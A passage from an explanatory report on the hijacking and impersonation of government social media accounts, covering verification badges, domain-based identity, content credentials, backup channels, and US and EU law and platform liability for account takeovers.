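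### How the public can check a message

A verification badge stays in place when a hijacker takes control of an account, so the hijacker's posts appear with the badge too. CISA warns that people are more likely to believe a false story at first if it comes from a verified account. Making badges harder to get would reduce impersonation but would make each badge more useful to a hijacker.

Some networks let an organisation use its web domain in its account name. On Bluesky, an office publishes a short record on its domain that points to its account, and the network checks that the two match. An impostor cannot do this with a .gov domain, because the US government issues those only to public bodies it has verified. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, an institution can run its own server so that its account names end in its own domain, as the European Commission has done.

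This would help readers recognise impostors like the one who chose "marco.rubio@state.gov" as a display name on Signal. It would not stop a hijacker from posting under a genuine name. However, an office that loses its Bluesky account can delete the record from its domain without the platform's help, and the network then stops treating the name as valid. An institution with its own Mastodon server also controls account recovery, but it has to secure the server, and the hacks of the Qatari and Polish news agencies show that public bodies can lose control of their own systems.

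Governments can also publish lists of their genuine accounts. An earlier *Social Media Cyber-Vandalism Toolkit* told federal agencies to add all their accounts to the U.S. Digital Registry, which Facebook and Google used to verify accounts. A list gives platforms a quick way to spot copies, though few people will look it up after seeing an alarming post. In August 2026, Graphika's *Coordinated Network Impersonates US Assistant Attorney General Across Platforms* (2026) identified a group of accounts on seven platforms posing as Colin McDonald of the Justice Department's fraud division, probably to cheat people who were already victims of fraud. McDonald could not have prevented this by securing his own accounts.

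Content credentials are signed data, attached to a file, that record who made it and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The publisher's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and uses a secret key to sign the hash and details such as the date and editing steps. A viewer's software computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the file since it was signed, the fingerprints do not match.

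Unlike a badge, the signature does not depend on the account, so someone who hijacks a ministry's X account but does not have its signing key cannot make a video that carries the ministry's signature. But many genuine files have no credentials, and platforms often strip them from uploaded files, so viewers can conclude little when they are missing. A hijacker could also post an old signed video with a misleading caption. Credentials would have exposed the fake Zelensky video only to viewers who knew that his real videos always carried them. They would have helped little in most of the other cases, because the hijackers posted plain text.

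A second channel is usually the best way to check a text post. The SEC's staff published their first warning through the chair's account, and Bentivegna used Facebook. The cyber-vandalism toolkit advises agencies to draft messages in advance for situations such as an unauthorised post or a locked-out administrator, and to keep a list of people to notify quickly. Hawaii's emergency agency had made no such preparations in 2018.

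The second channel should not share a phone number, mailbox or publishing tool with the first, or one intruder may take over both. Even a fast denial can fail if the audience distrusts the speaker, as many people distrusted Qatar. A hijacker can also use a stolen account to "deny" a genuine announcement, so an office should tell people beforehand which channel to believe if two disagree. The SEC named its website as authoritative, but this did little to help.

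### US law on hijacking and impersonation

Federal prosecutors can charge hijackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers, and under laws on fraud and identity theft, as they did with Eric Council Jr. Pretending to be a federal officer is a separate offence, punishable by up to three years in prison if the impostor acts in that role or uses it to demand or obtain something of value. These laws apply whether or not the offender uses AI. Finding the offender is harder. Investigators found offenders in the Twitter and SEC cases, but they have not publicly named anyone in the Rubio or Wiles impersonations.

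The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also has a civil rule, the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), which allows it to seek refunds and penalties in court. Under the text in CustomsMobile's *Impersonation of government prohibited* (2024), nobody may "materially and falsely pose as" a government entity or officer "in or affecting commerce". The FTC has obtained more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect in 2024 and removed 19 websites that impersonated the agency, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026).

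Because the rule refers to commerce, it applies to a scammer who advertises cryptocurrency in the name of a police force, but probably not to a hijacker who announces a false mobilisation. When the FTC issued the rule, it also asked whether to ban impersonating individuals and to penalise those who knowingly give scammers the means to impersonate others.

In September 2026 the FTC (2026) sought public comment on updating its impersonation rule to address platforms' role in scams. In its notice, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency criticised platforms that profit from promoting advertisers "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate". Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) reported that the agency had not yet proposed specific changes. The review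 concerns advertising, so even a strict new rule might not affect how platforms recover accounts.

A separate 1991 law covers automated phone calls. In February 2024, shortly after the false Biden call in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under that law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The ruling probably does not cover voicemails sent through an app such as Signal. Steven Kramer was fined for falsifying the caller's number, not under this ruling. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in 2025.

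Many states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, complained to the police that advertisements by her opponent, Dan Patrick, broke the state's ban on deceptive video close to an election. Patrick's campaign called them obvious parodies (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). Laws like this have to leave room for satire, and they cover only a short period. They also tend to target the person who makes or publishes the video. California tried to make large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck the law down in 2025, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

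Congress has considered bills aimed at AI impersonation. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would increase the penalties for fraud committed with AI and for using AI to impersonate federal officials. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Higher penalties would do little to deter foreign intelligence officers whom American police cannot arrest.

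### The Justice Department's task force

In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named with the Trump administration's official term for AI. According to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), it will pursue foreign states, criminal gangs and others who use AI for fraud. It will also absorb the unit the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court, so the same group will prosecute AI impersonation and contest some state regulation of AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force as coordinating both civil and criminal enforcement.

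Prosecutors have already charged three men over a $129 million scheme that used AI to impersonate company executives, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026).

On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) published guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". This is good advice for anyone running an AI support agent. Tighter limits on Meta's recovery tool might have prevented the Instagram takeovers, and closer monitoring might have shortened them.

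But the guidance does not require companies to follow that advice. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. Prosecutors consider a compliance programme when deciding how to treat a company they suspect of a crime, but a company that carelessly lets criminals take its customers' accounts has not necessarily committed one.

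### European rules

EU law asks more of platforms.

| Law | Applies from | Most relevant duties |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Protect personal data; report breaches to a regulator, normally within 72 hours |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first very large platforms; 17 February 2024 in full | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public security, among others |
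| NIS 2 Directive | 18 October 2024 | Social networks must manage cybersecurity risks and warn authorities of significant incidents within 24 hours |
| AI Act, transparency rules | 2 August 2026 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; mark AI-generated content; disclose deepfakes |

The NIS 2 Directive comes closest to imposing a general duty to keep accounts secure, since it covers access controls and explicitly applies to social networks. It takes effect through national laws, which several member states passed late. The Digital Services Act does not set standards for logins or account recovery, but regulators could still argue that a platform whose recovery system lets attackers take over government accounts has failed to reduce a risk to public security. The act also lets the Commission require very large platforms to take special measures in a serious crisis, though this procedure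 is too slow to remove a false post within minutes.

The AI Act's transparency rules would have made little difference in the known cases. Attackers who hijack an account will not label their deepfakes. Machine-readable marks from commercial generators could help platforms detect some fakes, but a person running an open model can remove the function that adds them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks. Support assistants must now tell European customers that they are AI, unless this is obvious, but this disclosure does not help them detect people trying to steal accounts.

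### What a platform owes to a public body

In the United States, platforms appear to have no specific legal duty to keep a public body's account secure or to return it within a set time. The 2020 proposal by New York regulators could have created such a duty, but Congress has not adopted it. Congress can set deadlines for platforms, as it did in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives them 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent.

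Breach-notification laws require companies to tell people, and often a state authority, when certain kinds of personal information have been exposed. Meta notified Instagram users almost three weeks after it discovered the breach. Such a notice can help an owner guard against identity theft, but it comes far too late to correct a false post. The laws also do not require a platform to warn the followers who saw the post.

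An office could try to sue the platform, but the standard terms of X and Meta have long capped their liability at $100 or the customer's recent payments, whichever is greater. Section 230 is another obstacle. In 2024 a California appeals court held that it barred most of the claims in a lawsuit by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others over hijacked YouTube channels that used his image in bitcoin scams. The court allowed the plaintiffs to revise a claim based on the channels' verification badges, because YouTube itself had supplied them. It did not find YouTube liable, but its reasoning suggests that a platform may be more exposed to liability for displaying a verification badge on a hijacked account than for carrying the hijacker's posts.

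The FTC can act against companies that mislead customers about security or fail to take reasonable care of their data. It acted against Twitter after an intruder gained administrative control of the site in 2009 and sent a false offer of free petrol from Barack Obama's account. Twitter settled and accepted a 20-year order that required a security programme. The order was still in force when attackers gained access to Obama's account again in 2020.

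State attorneys general have mostly had to ask platforms for help. In March 2024, a bipartisan group of them urged Meta to invest more in preventing account takeovers and helping victims. In Michigan alone, complaints about locked accounts had risen from 50 in 2022 to 185 in 2023, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta to Protect User Accounts* (2024). Two years later, Meta's attempt to speed up account recovery led to the Instagram breach.

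A European ministry has a somewhat better chance of compensation. The Digital Services Act lets users, including organisations, seek damages for losses that a platform causes by breaking the act. The ministry would still have to show which obligation the platform broke and put a value on the loss, and the loss is difficult to value when the main harm is public confusion.

Governments could also negotiate better terms with platforms without waiting for new laws. The US General Services Administration already negotiates special terms of service for federal agencies, mainly because they cannot legally accept some of the standard terms. Future agreements could require a registered emergency contact, a delay before anyone new gains control of an account, and immediate notice of any request to recover it. A government that is unwilling to leave a platform has limited bargaining power, but these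 measures would cost a large company little.
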